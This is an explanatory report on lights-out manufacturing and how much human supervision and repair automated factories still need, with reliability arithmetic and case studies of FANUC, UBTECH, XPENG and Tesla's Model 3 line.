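# Human oversight and failure cascades in fully automated production and maintenance

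## What full automation of production and repair means

Lights-out production is manufacturing that runs for a stated period with nobody on the factory floor. It is called lights-out because machines work as well in the dark, and they mostly don't need heating or air-conditioning either. A machine shop that runs by itself from six in the evening until six in the morning is lights-out only for those twelve hours. TWI, an engineering research institute, describes a lights-out factory as unmanned for a large part of its operating time, and the consultancy EY describes lines that can run unattended "for a specified time".

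IBM built a lights-out plant in Texas in 1980 to assemble computer keyboards. According to Lux Research's *Lights-Out Manufacturing*, IBM later shut it down because its fixed tooling could not adapt to variations in the product. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has run production cells unattended for weeks at a time. But lights-out manufacturing remains uncommon. A 2025 trade magazine article, Inbound Logistics' *Shining a Light on Dark Factories*, found it in only "a few highly automated and roboticized locations".

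Running a factory without people requires automating production, fault detection and repair, and a firm can automate each separately. Faults can be hard to detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a laboratory robot transferring material. If torque rises while the arm barely moves, something has probably jammed. If the arm moves normally but the balance reading does not change, the robot has transferred nothing, and only a monitor that tracks the task as well as the motion will detect the failure. Repair then requires a diagnosis. A robot finger that stops may have hit an obstacle, reached a current limit, overheated or lost its connection, and each problem needs a different fix.

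Factories called "lights-out" generally automate production and some fault detection, but leave most repair to people. *Physical AI* similarly argues that human work shifts to handling exceptions, supervision and maintenance, and that the cost of this work becomes a primary economic variable.

### Degrees of human supervision

Engineers describe human supervision by the person's position relative to the machine's "loop" of sensing and acting. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person out of the loop only learns of actions afterwards.

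*Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026) describes a design for a robot cell that takes apart electric-vehicle batteries with a person in the loop. When the cell cannot remove a corroded or broken screw, it pauses until a remote operator deals with the problem and restarts it. The cell does its routine steps alone, so the person is in the loop only for the exceptions. For supervision on the loop, Siemens sells factory software that lets people oversee lights-out operations remotely and alerts them when they need to intervene. The out-of-the-loop arrangement is the oldest of the three. TWI describes workers who loaded the machines at the end of the day shift and left them to run until they had finished, so if a tool broke overnight, the workers did not find out until morning.

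A single plant can mix all three. For example, it might let machines cut parts with nobody watching but require a technician's approval for every repair. Almost all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that the current default for AI decisions is in the loop, with a person approving them, though many expected a move to on the loop as confidence grows. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human". According to Bassetti Group's *Gartner Manufacturing Predicts*, the research firm Gartner expects semiautonomous AI agents (AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal) to run 10% of key production, quality and maintenance uses by 2030, up from 2% today, with people keeping the final approval.

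### The general case for and against

Full automation can reduce spending on labour, which TWI puts at 30% to 60% of a product's manufacturing cost. A factory without workers can also run at night, at weekends and on holidays. In a survey published by Supply Chain Management Review, almost two-thirds of respondents saw gains in output and running time as the top benefits. Dassault Systèmes' *Gartner ® Report*, a software vendor's page, also lists more consistent quality and some relief from labour shortages. Automation improves safety by keeping workers away from hazardous machinery, which matters most in places like mines and refineries, where access is difficult and failures are dangerous. Managers seem to find the case persuasive, at least in principle. When Gartner (2025) surveyed 128 leaders with responsibility for manufacturing or supply chains, automation with minimal human oversight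 ranked among the top three sources of competitive advantage for the next three years. However, two-thirds of organisations were not redesigning their operations as aggressively as Gartner thinks this requires.

One argument against full automation is that nobody is there to catch rare faults. TWI suspects that so few unmanned factories exist because people are still the best way to solve manufacturing problems as they arise. Respondents to the Supply Chain Management Review survey ranked undetected quality problems as the biggest hurdle after cost. Tractian's *Lights-out Manufacturing*, a vendor's glossary and not a neutral source, warns that a failure in an unmanned plant often causes secondary damage before anyone responds. A slower problem is skill decay, the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice. It erodes manual fallback, which is people's ability to keep production going,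 or restore it, without the automation. Failures can also spread. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) credits factories run by AI agents with faster reconfiguration after a disturbance, but it also lists failure modes that conventional automation lacks, such as agents whose individually sensible choices combine badly, and chains of decisions across several agents that people cannot easily follow.

### Fifty stations in a row

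If a production line has n stations in series, each completes its operation with probability r, and faults at different stations are independent, then the probability of a full cycle without a failure is r^n. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, calculate that for 50 stations this probability is 0.605 when r = 0.99, 0.951 when r = 0.999 and 0.995 when r = 0.9999. So if each of the 50 stations fails once in a hundred operations, about two cycles in five will include a failure.

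Fang and colleagues derive staffing levels from these figures. At 0.99, the line needs near-continuous human monitoring. At 0.999, it fails about once in 20 cycles, and intermittent supervision is enough. At 0.9999, they think a remote team can handle the exceptions with nobody on site. These thresholds come from theory in a working paper, not from factory measurements, and all three authors list a robotics company among their affiliations.

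The last step looks too quick. At 0.9999 the line still stops about once in 200 cycles. If a cycle takes one minute, that is a stop every three hours and twenty minutes, and the chance of getting through an eight-hour night without one is only about 9%. To get through nine nights in ten, each station could fail no more than about once in 230,000 operations. So remote staffing works at 0.9999 only if the remote worker can clear most stops from a screen, and a jammed part usually needs hands. (There is also an ambiguity in the paper. It defines reliability as the probability of running for a whole shift without human intervention, but then counts failures per operation. On the per-shift definition, 0.9999 would mean one stop in about 200 shifts, and an empty factory would be quite reasonable.)

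It is also hard to know that a station is this reliable. *Physical AI* points out that after twenty successes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, showing that a station fails no more than once in 10,000 operations takes about 30,000 operations without a failure.

Automatic retries make a long task much more likely to succeed. *Physical AI* gives the example of a 50-step task in which each step has a 98% chance of success, so the whole task has a 36% chance. If the machine detects 90% of its failures and one recovery attempt works 80% of the time, each step succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9944, and the whole task with probability 76%. Halving the failure rate to 1% per step, without retries, would raise the whole task's chance only to 61%. These figures are illustrative, not measured robot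 performance. They also leave out recovery time, which can keep output per hour very low even if every task eventually succeeds.

### Why repair time matters as much as reliability

The r^n formula gives how often a line stops, but not how long it stays stopped. To account for both, engineers use MTBF, the mean working time between failures, and MTTR, the mean time to repair. MTTR includes the wait for a repairer, which grows when a factory sends its workers home. Together, the two averages determine availability, the share of scheduled time in which a machine or line can work.

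Consider a line with no storage space between its stations, so that one broken station stops all the others. Assume too that stations fail only while they are running. Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, a set of MIT lecture slides, proves a result for such lines known as Buzacott's formula. For n identical stations it comes to:

availability = 1 / (1 + n × MTTR / MTBF)

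On a line of 50 stations, each with an MTBF of 500 hours, a station fails about once every 10 running hours. If repair takes 2 hours, the line needs 12 hours to get 10 hours of work done, and its availability is 83%. If the same repair starts only after a 12-hour overnight delay, the line needs 24 hours for 10 hours of work, and availability falls to 42%, even though the machines are just as reliable.

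Availability here depends only on the ratio of MTTR to MTBF. To get back to 83% without a night repairer, the firm would need stations that run 3,500 hours between failures, seven times as long. The 42% figure is the worst case because it assumes every fault waits overnight. If half of the faults happened while a repair crew was on site, the average repair would take 8 hours and availability would be 56%, which is still poor.

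Buffers, stores of part-finished goods between stations, reduce this effect. When a station breaks down, the stations after it can keep working until their stock runs out, and the stations before it can keep working until the buffers ahead of them fill up. Gershwin shows that with unlimited buffers, the slowest machine alone determines the speed of the line. The table applies this to the same 50 stations. It also includes the case where stations can fail while idle, in which the line's availability is the product of the stations' availabilities, as in *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016), a text on particle accelerators.

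| 50 stations, MTBF of 500 hours | Repair takes 2 hours | Repair takes 14 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No buffers, failures only while running | 83% | 42% |
| No buffers, failures also while idle | 82% | 25% |
| Unlimited buffers | 99.6% | 97.3% |

Real buffers are finite and require floor space, inventory and time, but even small ones can be worthwhile. *Manufacturing Systems Overview* (Gershwin, 2018) describes an automated printer assembly system at Hewlett-Packard in the 1990s. The company invested $25 million in a design with 100 process steps and essentially no buffers. Planners expected about 370,000 printers a month, assuming that each machine would be about 99% efficient and each operation would take nine seconds. Data from the first two installations indicated a capacity of about 125,000, less than the 200,000 that the existing manual assembly could make. Redesigning the machines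 was not feasible, so the company added buffers that held about 30 minutes of material. This raised capacity to over 250,000 a month for about $1.4 million.

Half an hour of buffer was enough because it was a few times the machines' mean repair time, but it would do little for a fault that waits overnight. At nine seconds per part, 30 minutes of material is 200 parts, while covering a 14-hour stop would take 5,600 parts at each gap between stations. Buffers therefore suit plants where people or machines fix faults quickly, not unattended night shifts.

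### When faults are not independent

Most of this arithmetic treats faults as independent, but in practice they often come in groups. In a cascade, a failure in one part causes others to fail in turn. For example, a bearing seizes, the motor driving it overheats and burns out, and the burnt-out motor damages its power supply. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a fault, a supply or a design. For example, fifty robots that receive the same faulty software update all go wrong at once, without any robot causing another to fail.

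Cascades mainly affect the repair side of the calculation. The proof of Buzacott's formula assumes at most one machine is down at a time. After a cascade, the repairer finds several broken machines, some of which may hide the original fault, so the mean time to repair (MTTR) rises when a short repair would be most valuable.

Common causes of failure make backups and retries less effective. If two machines are each down 1% of the time, independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time. If all their failures have a shared cause, both are down 1% of the time and the spare machine provides no protection. Likewise, a second attempt at a grasp will probably fail if the same badly calibrated camera guides it. *Physical AI* says that shared calibration errors, accumulated wear and contamination invalidate its retry formula. Common causes can also make r^n too pessimistic. If fifty stations with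 r = 0.99 only ever failed together, the line would complete 99% of cycles instead of 60.5%, but each failure would stop all fifty stations.

The two problems also need different remedies. Buffers and fast automatic stops can contain a cascade, but they don't fix a flaw that every machine already has. For that, it helps if the machines are not all identical at once. *Physical AI* recommends giving new robot software first to a small, supervised part of a fleet while other robots stay on the old version for comparison. If failures rise among the updated robots, the operator halts the rollout and takes those robots out of service while the rest of the fleet keeps working.

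## Factories where robots build robots: FANUC, UBTECH and XPENG

FANUC's factories in Japan are the strongest evidence that a company can run much of its production with few people on the floor. FANUC makes industrial robots, machine tools and the controllers for them, and has used its own products to automate its plants for more than 30 years. More than 4,000 of its robots were working in those plants by the end of 2021, according to an interview with Shinichi Tanzawa, the president of FANUC Europe, in the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation (*Leading by example*, 2021). Two Chinese companies, UBTECH and XPENG, started production lines for humanoid robots in September 2026. They also describe their lines as highly automated, but the lines have hardly any operating record yet.

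Nearly all the detail about these plants comes from the companies that own them. FANUC also has a commercial reason to promote its automation, since Tanzawa said the company automates its factories to prove what its products can do.

### A part's route through the Tsukuba factory

FANUC opened its Tsukuba machining factory in September 2018. The plant covers about 40,000 square metres in Ibaraki Prefecture. It machines components for robot models such as the ARC Mate and the R-2000, according to *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, a page on FANUC's website.

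Raw workpieces arrive jumbled. A robot has to work out how one is lying, grip it and lift it clear of the others, which engineers call bin picking. The robot uses an electromagnet or a vacuum hand, depending on the material. It can also switch between hands with different fingertips, because robot components have complex shapes. Driverless carts link the receiving area to machining, finishing and inspection.

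The machining takes place in 13 systems of robot cells. Each system has four to six machine tools and four to six robots, for a total of 52 to 78 of each. In a cell, a robot finds the workpiece with a vision sensor, grips it with a hand that adjusts to its size, and places it on a jig, which holds it still during cutting. A robot removes it afterwards. FANUC runs these cells for long hours with nobody present.

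The main threat to output is then the minor stoppage, such as a camera that fails to find a part. A person could clear it in seconds, but in an empty building it can cost the rest of the night. FANUC's solution is for the cell to repeat the failed step automatically. Suppose the camera misses one part in a hundred and a cell handles 500 parts in a night. Without retries, the cell would meet about five misses a night, and the first would end the night's work. With one retry, and if a second miss is independent of the first, the cell would get stuck only about once in 20 nights. (These numbers are invented, because FANUC gives no failure rates.)

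The layout probably helps as well, because cells that work side by side can fail one at a time, whereas the 50-station line in the previous section stopped whenever one station failed. If each of the 13 systems had a one-in-ten chance of breaking down on a given night, all 13 would run until morning only about one night in four. But if breakdowns came halfway through the night on average, the plant would lose only about 5% of its nightly output. These figures assume that the systems break down independently, which may not hold because they share carts, a power supply and a monitoring network.

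Cutting leaves small, sharp ridges of metal called burrs. At Tsukuba, a large robot holds each part while a small robot removes the burrs. Workers used to clamp each part into a jig for this, but they no longer need to because the large robot can turn the part to any angle. FANUC has also automated feeding parts into a coordinate measuring machine, which checks their dimensions. A conveyor then takes finished components to the robot factory next door for assembly.

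### What people still do at FANUC

FANUC describes Tsukuba as automated "from input to output", but it lists visual inspection and screw inspection among the processes that are difficult to automate. Screw inspection probably means checking the threads that the machines have cut. Visual inspection is hard to automate because an inspector looks for scratches, pits and other defects that may not be on any list, whereas a measuring machine checks the dimensions in its program. FANUC also monitors the temperature and humidity at Tsukuba, partly to prevent heatstroke, which suggests that people work in the building at least some of the time.

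People also do some of the assembly. The degree of automation varies a lot between the plants described in FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*. Robots make servo amplifiers, which supply power to a robot's motors, from mounting circuit boards through to testing. Robots also assemble the automatic tool changers for the Robodrill, a small machining centre. But workers assemble the Robodrill's spindles, the rotating shafts that drive the cutting tool, alongside collaborative robots, which are designed to share a workspace with people. Workers and collaborative robots also assemble the heavy parts of FANUC's injection-moulding and wire-cutting machines.

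FANUC says the robots it makes are automatically moved to a test area and automatically tested through continuous operation. It does not claim that robots do every step of the assembly before that.

FANUC's automation extends well beyond final assembly. Its robots cast, bend and deburr metal parts for motors, remove and measure pressed parts, and paint, wash and mask robot parts. "Robots building robots" fairly describes much of this chain, although people remain at several points along it.

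Tanzawa said that in some of FANUC's factories "only a handful of people are working" while the plant runs, but he gave no headcount. He said most of the people in the factories are engineers rather than manual workers, and that they get an automatic alarm on their phones when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, these engineers are on the loop.

### The month without people

A famous claim about FANUC is that its robots build other robots unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time. Lam (2025), in *No lights, no workers*, attributes it to CNN Money. In that version, FANUC's facility near Mount Fuji was running this way by 2003 and making about 50 robots a day. FANUC had launched its first fully automated line two years earlier.

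FANUC now makes the more modest claim that its robot cells make unmanned operation possible "for long hours, including nights and weekends". A weekend, from Friday evening to Monday morning, is about 60 hours, or a twelfth of a 30-day month.

The press claim is about building robots near Mount Fuji in 2003, while FANUC's wording is about machining parts at its headquarters and at Tsukuba. The Tsukuba plant did not exist until 2018, so the press claim cannot be about that plant. FANUC's current wording neither contradicts nor confirms the older story.

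If the line again has 50 stations in a row and they break down at random, each station would have to run for about six years between failures, on average, to give the line an even chance of 30 days without a breakdown. For an even chance of getting through a 60-hour weekend, the average would have to be about six months, which is demanding but believable for good equipment. Six years would be hard to achieve at every station, although parallel cells and automatic retries would lower the requirement, because only faults that stop everything and that the machines cannot clear would count.

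Materials would also be a difficulty. At 50 robots a day, an unattended month would use up the parts for 1,500 robots, and something would have to bring those parts in and take the finished robots away. Lam does not report who or what did this, how often production stopped, or whether anybody came in to restart it. A plant with nobody on the floor and an engineer on call might reasonably count as unsupervised, but it still depends on people.

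The month of unattended operation is therefore best treated as an unverified maximum, though individual cells may well have reached it. FANUC now vouches only for unattended operation at night and on weekends.

### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, started production at its plant in Liuzhou, in the southern region of Guangxi, on 12 September 2026. The plant makes the Walker S and Cruzr series, which UBTECH sells for industrial work. According to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, which draws on the company's announcement, UBTECH designed the plant to make 10,000 robots a year and finish one every 10 minutes.

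MixNews, a Russian-language news site in Latvia, points out that the ten-minute figure is the interval between finished robots, not the time it takes to build one. Testing alone takes more than four hours per robot, so at full speed at least 24 robots would be under test at any moment.

The planned figures also imply something about working hours. Ten thousand robots at 10 minutes each take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. A line that kept up the same pace day and night would make more than 52,000 a year. UBTECH's planned capacity therefore looks like that of a factory working one day shift, not a lights-out factory. (Another possibility is that 10 minutes is a peak rate, which the line cannot keep up for long.)

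UBTECH uses the phrase "robots building robots" for this plant, but the humanoids there mostly fetch and carry. Two models, the Cruzr Y1 and the Cruzr S2, work with human operators to stack and unstack pallets, load parts and move materials, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Final assembly relies instead on collaborative robots, driverless vehicles, worktables that rotate 360 degrees, and power-assist manipulators. A power-assist manipulator takes the weight of a part while a person guides it, which suggests that people do some of the final assembly.

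A more explicit Vietnamese report, Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, describes robot arms that help workers tighten screws, of which each humanoid has more than 2,000. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, describes a more automated process, in which robots with cameras and touch sensors pick up and install small components with minimal human intervention. It does not say which robots do this, or for how many of the steps. Both accounts could be true if machines fit some of the components and workers fit the rest. MixNews notes that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own.

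Those 2,000 screws help explain why every robot needs so much testing. If each screw goes in correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000, about 18% of robots will still have at least one bad screw. Reducing that to 2% requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000 screws. UBTECH also passes each finished robot through a brightly lit tunnel to check its surface from every side. FANUC finds this kind of inspection hard to automate, and UBTECH has not said whether a camera or a person does it.

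Planned capacity is also far above recent sales. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened. That is about 1,800 a year, less than a fifth of Liuzhou's planned output. Most of the 16,123 humanoids that UBTECH sold in those six months were smaller models. But sales of the full-size machines grew from only about 45 in the first half of 2025, so the plant may not stay underused for long. Analysts cited by Khaama Press doubt that the world market can absorb 10,000 humanoids a year in the near term, because most industrial buyers are still running pilot projects.

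### XPENG's IRON line

XPENG, an electric car maker based in Guangzhou, announced on 8 September 2026 that its production line for IRON, a humanoid robot, had begun operating. The first IRON walked off the line on its own. XPENG (2026) said it had automated more than 80% of the facility's core processes. If so, this is a change for the industry. Until now, humanoid makers have mostly relied on small batches and labour-intensive, semi-manual assembly, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026).

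However, XPENG's 80% figure counts core processes, and people could still do most of the work. Imagine a line with ten core processes, where machines do eight of them in two minutes each and people do the other two in 20 minutes each. The line would be 80% automated by XPENG's measure, but people would do 40 of the 56 minutes of work. Any work that XPENG does not count as a core process, perhaps rework or fitting covers, would add to the total. The company has not said which processes are in the 80%. Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* notes that it also gave no rated capacity, cycle time, yield or production cost. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, has used similar wording. Lam quotes its chief executive as saying of its phone factory that "100% of the key processes are automated".

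XPENG gave more details at a company event on 25 November but did not say how work was divided between people and machines. Its chairman, He Xiaopeng, said that the first IRON had passed production validation and that the company had built a "fully automated assembly line", in the words of Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). It is unclear whether XPENG automated the remaining processes in the eleven weeks since September or simply dropped the qualification. In September XPENG was aiming to start mass production at the end of 2026, but in November it gave the date as January 2027 (XPENG, 2026).

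Faisal (2026), in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor*, reports that the line is designed to finish one robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity. The table shows how many robots the two companies would build in a year at their design speeds if nothing broke down, alongside actual sales.

| | UBTECH, Liuzhou | XPENG, IRON line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned interval between finished robots | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
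| Robots a year on one day shift (2,000 hours) | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| Robots a year running day and night | about 52,600 | about 210,000 |
| Sales so far | 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened | None by late November 2026 |

The zero for XPENG comes from BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy*, although Faisal reports that the company had secured a first purchase order. Humanoid.guide, citing the news site Electrek, reports that XPENG aims to build more than 1,000 robots a month at first and a million a year by 2030. A million a year would take nearly five such lines running nonstop.

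IRON's first job will be as a trainee sales assistant in XPENG's Chinese showrooms in early 2027, rather than building other IRONs, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026). He Xiaopeng said that its hand capabilities were still at an early stage and that it was better suited to stable, repetitive tasks. Each hand has 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move), and assembling one is presumably beyond IRON's current abilities.

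### Who repairs the machines

When the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted production around the world, FANUC's factories ran without interruption, according to Tanzawa. This is good evidence that the company has replaced a lot of routine labour, especially the loading, carrying and deburring that used to keep people beside the machines. Humanoids have begun to do similar work elsewhere. MixNews describes a trial at BMW's factory in Spartanburg in the United States, where Figure 02, a robot made by the American company Figure AI, positioned metal parts for welding. Over ten months of 2025 it helped to make more than 30,000 cars. All of these jobs repeat the same motion with parts that hardly vary.

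But some labour moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. According to He Xiaopeng, nearly 10,000 hardware, software and production staff from XPENG's car division were supporting the development of its robot, which had not yet gone on sale.

The pandemic record is weaker evidence about maintenance staff, because Tanzawa did not say that FANUC's engineers stayed away. FANUC has automated a few jobs that border on maintenance. Its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant, new in 2024, that automatically changes chuck jaws (the clamps that grip a part in a lathe) and supplies cutting fluid. UBTECH claims that its Walker S2 can swap its own battery in about three minutes, which removes one cause of downtime. These tasks are predictable and require no diagnosis. XPENG says that IRON can monitor its own health and report abnormal conditions, but somebody still has to do the repair.

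At FANUC's repair factory, automation currently seems to stop after washing and drying. FANUC's *Service* reports that the company carries out about 80,000 repairs a year in Japan, or roughly 320 per working day. An automatic washing machine first cleans the broken unit, with the help of "robots or other means", and a furnace dries it overnight. FANUC describes no other steps as the work of machines. It does not say who or what then finds the fault, opens the unit and replaces the parts, but presumably technicians do.

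Every broken unit can go through the same wash, but the repair depends on the fault. Some of the products are more than 40 years old. The factory stocks 19,000 types of spare part, and when one runs out, FANUC has to find a substitute or redesign it. Repairs also include replacing parts that are only starting to deteriorate, and deciding which ones takes judgement.

Customers rely on people as well. FANUC employs more than 2,400 service engineers and support staff around the world to answer calls, visit factories and manage spare parts. It sells software that predicts failures in robots and machine tools so that customers can plan repairs before a breakdown, but an engineer may still have to carry them out. FANUC says it aims to shorten the average wait for service, which would make its customers' machines available more of the time. In Japan, it charges extra for service at night and on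 Sundays and holidays, when an unattended factory is most likely to be running. When floods hit parts of Japan in 2025, FANUC's staff went in before the power was back and washed and dried customers' machines, replaced parts and leveled the equipment again.

None of the three companies has published how many hours of maintenance its plant needs for each robot it builds, or how often someone has to step in during an unattended night. Without those figures, having few workers on the factory floor doesn't show that a plant needs few people for maintenance. A plant could replace most of its machine operators and still need more technicians than before. Khaama Press reports that economists expect a similar shift across the economy, with automation replacing some repetitive work while demand grows for people who can maintain robots.

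## Tesla's Model 3 line: automation that was taken out again

In 2017 and 2018, Tesla automated production of the Model 3, its first mass-market car, more heavily than almost any other carmaker had automated a new car, then removed some of the automation to get the cars built. Tesla assembled the Model 3 at Fremont, California, and made the battery packs at Gigafactory 1 in Nevada. MIT Technology Review's *Tesla's Next Broken Promise* described the original plan as a factory in which human workers "will all but vanish". Tesla's internal name for this factory was the "alien dreadnought".

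### Targets and output

In August 2017, Tesla (2017) told shareholders it was confident of building just over 1,500 Model 3s by the end of September and reaching 5,000 a week by the end of the year. It built 260 by the end of September, according to Fortune (2018). In November, Tesla (2017) postponed the 5,000 target to late in the first quarter of 2018. In January, Electrek (2018) reported that Tesla had postponed it again, to the end of June, and set an interim target of 2,500 a week for the end of March. Tesla (2018) repeated both targets in February, but warned that the production increase so far had shown how hard it was to forecast the rate on a given date. It missed the March target, building 2,020 cars in a week, according to Fortune (2018). At the start of July, Tesla (2018) announced that it had built 5,031 in the last seven days of June.

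| Date | Tesla's target for the Model 3 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2017 | just over 1,500 cars | 260 cars |
| End of December 2017 | 5,000 a week | 793 in the last seven working days |
| End of March 2018 | 5,000 a week, later cut to 2,500 | 2,020 in a week |
| End of June 2018 | 5,000 a week | 5,031 in the last seven days |

The June figure was a peak, as Tesla built 28,578 Model 3s in the whole quarter, or about 2,200 a week. Tesla (2018) reported that it made about 5,000 a week again several times in July. It therefore met its target six months late, but it did not reach the 10,000 a week it had also planned for some point in 2018. At the start of 2019, Tesla (2019) was aiming for 7,000 a week at Fremont by the end of that year.

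### What failed, and what people took over

The earliest bottleneck was in Nevada, on the line that packages battery cells into modules. Suppliers had built key parts of the first two of the line's four zones, and Tesla had to take over and redesign both zones. Tesla also added semi-automated lines alongside the original ones. By May 2018 it had largely overcome the problem.

The best-known failure became another machine in Nevada, which was meant to pick up fibreglass mats and glue them to the top of the battery pack. Chief executive Elon Musk called it "fluffer bot" on a call with investors in May 2018, transcribed in Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). The machine used a vision system, but it often either failed to pick up the mat or put it in a random place, and the line kept stopping. Tesla then tested a car with and without the mats and found no difference in cabin noise, so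 the part was unnecessary. "We automated some pretty silly things," Musk said on the call, as Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018) also reported.

At Fremont, the main trouble was moving parts to the line. In April 2018 Musk told CBS News that Tesla had scrapped a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" because it did not work (*Tesla CEO Elon Musk, stressed but "optimistic," predicts big increase*). Components go into the painted body on GA3, the main general assembly line, which Tesla had designed around hundreds of robotic lifters to deliver them. The lifters were often out of action, and the line was so densely packed that raising its output became much harder than Tesla had expected.

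Robots were also bad at bolting down seats and connecting their wiring, according to a New York Times report relayed by Fortune (2018). Yet two months earlier, Tesla had listed seat installation among its automation successes. Perhaps the robots could lift a heavy seat into the car, the step that strains a worker's back, but could not reliably bolt it down and connect its wiring.

In its May 2018 letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly". It had switched to semi-automated or manual work in parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moves materials, and two steps of general assembly. General assembly had fewer than 50 steps, so Tesla was reversing a small share of its automation. In April, Musk had called the excessive automation his own mistake and written, "Humans are underrated," in a Twitter post quoted by Fortune (2018).

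AIwire (2018) reported that Tesla was hiring 400 workers a week for assembly tasks. Managers also sped up the line by reprogramming robots to make fewer welds on each chassis, without reassigning the omitted welds.

In June, Tesla added a general assembly line, GA4, in a tent. According to Kelleher (2018), Musk said a team had built it in three weeks with "minimal resources". Bloomberg's *Hell for Elon Musk Is a Midsize Sedan* describes it as having no fancy robotic systems. Its layout resembled Tesla's older assembly line for the Model S and Model X. GA4 made roughly 20% of the Model 3s in the last week of June, or about 1,000 cars. The automated line, GA3, made the remaining 4,000 or so, but would have missed the target on its own.

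Musk called the tent line "way better" than the indoor line, which had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Dave Sullivan, an analyst who used to supervise Ford factories, told Fortune (2018) that if this was true, either somebody had made very bad decisions about the indoor line or Tesla had other problems it had yet to find. Tesla later claimed only that quality and production cost were roughly equal on the two lines. Even that was a poor result for the automated line, which was supposed to be cheaper to run.

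### Why the robots made production slower

A robot that repeats a fixed motion needs the part to be in the same place and the same shape every time. A steel panel meets this condition, but fibreglass mats and cables bend differently each time they are picked up. A person adjusts to a bent cable without thinking, while a machine has to detect the bend, work out a new grip and then check that the plug has clicked into place. Tesla had tried to make this easier by giving the Model 3 a single body frame, where the Model S had more than 80, and a wiring harness (the bundle of cables that runs through the car) with half the usual mass. Simplifying the car removes differences between cars, but the cables still bend.

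One stopped robot can also stop its neighbours, as on the line of 50 stations described earlier. Tesla has not published the lifters' failure rates, but a hypothetical example shows how demanding the design was. Suppose a line has 300 lifters that fail independently, and it stops whenever one of them is down. If each lifter works 99.9% of the time, the line can run 74% of the time. If each works 99.5% of the time, the line can run only 22% of the time. GA3's density probably made the problem worse, because a tightly packed line has little room for buffers of parts or for people to step in.

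Musk said that a machine as complicated as fluffer bot needed expensive maintenance engineers around the clock, and that they cost far more than paying people to place the mats. This is plausible. At 5,000 cars a week, and assuming half a minute per mat, placing them by hand takes about 42 hours of work a week, while keeping one engineer on duty day and night takes 168. An engineer could look after several machines, but one that keeps failing would take up a lot of that time. Musk also said that the cost of these engineers may not show up fully in a car's gross margin, so an accountant could easily mistake such a machine for a saving.

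Finally, automating a process before it is stable tends to make its faults harder to remove. A supervisor can tell a worker to stop fitting a useless part, but a company that has built a robot, a vision system and a section of the line around that part has more reason to keep trying to make the equipment work. The mats were one such part. Musk's other example was a port in the battery pack for a front motor. Tesla cut the port in every pack, then sealed it with a plate on cars that had no front motor, which added cost, a manufacturing step and something else that could fail.

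Automation caused only part of the delay. Tesla also blamed the complexity of the battery module's design, and Musk told CBS News that the company had put too much new technology into the Model 3 at once, when it "should have been staged".

### General Motors and NUMMI

General Motors had a similar experience in the 1980s, when it spent heavily on robots, most visibly at its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, and was disappointed by the results. NUMMI, its joint venture with Toyota, began building cars in 1984 with less automation, Toyota's production methods and many workers whom GM had laid off. NUMMI used an old GM factory at Fremont, which Tesla later bought.

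The best-known measurements are in *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990), which is based on an MIT study of car plants. In 1987, assembling a car took 19 hours of labour at NUMMI and 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. NUMMI's cars had 45 assembly defects per 100, about a third of Framingham's rate. Because Framingham was a conventional plant, not one of GM's robotised ones, these figures show how much a plant's organisation matters but are only indirect evidence about robots.

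The most automated plant in the book's study, in Europe, had automated 48% of its assembly steps, yet needed 70% more labour than the most efficient plant, which had automated 34%. Across the study, more automated plants tended to need less labour, but badly organised high-tech plants added about as many technical and service workers as they removed from the line. Musk's complaint about fluffer bot was much the same.

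### The case that Tesla was only too early

Tesla believed that its automation strategy was right but its timing was wrong. It described the manual work as temporary and said it was working towards having "full automation take back over". Deepak Ahuja, the chief financial officer, told investors that Tesla would remove much of the added labour once production had stabilised and it had found smart ways to automate "where it makes sense".

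Some of the Model 3 automation seems to have needed more time and debugging rather than removal. Stamping, body welding, painting, powertrain assembly and battery pack assembly all remained highly automated. In May 2018, when general assembly was the biggest risk to the production target, the almost entirely automated body shop could already handle more than 3,000 cars a week. The fully automated fourth zone of the battery module line had also reached a sustained rate of 3,000 a week. Doug Field, a senior Tesla engineer, said that many of the large gains had come from better software, with no change to the machines.

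Tesla's later results are harder to interpret. Labour hours per Model 3 fell by about 65% in the second half of 2018, but by only about 20% in the last quarter. This implies a drop of roughly 56% in the third quarter, straight after the June scramble, and much of that drop was probably recovery from an unusually bad starting point. Tesla did not attribute the fall in hours to automation, and it still planned more automation projects for 2019.

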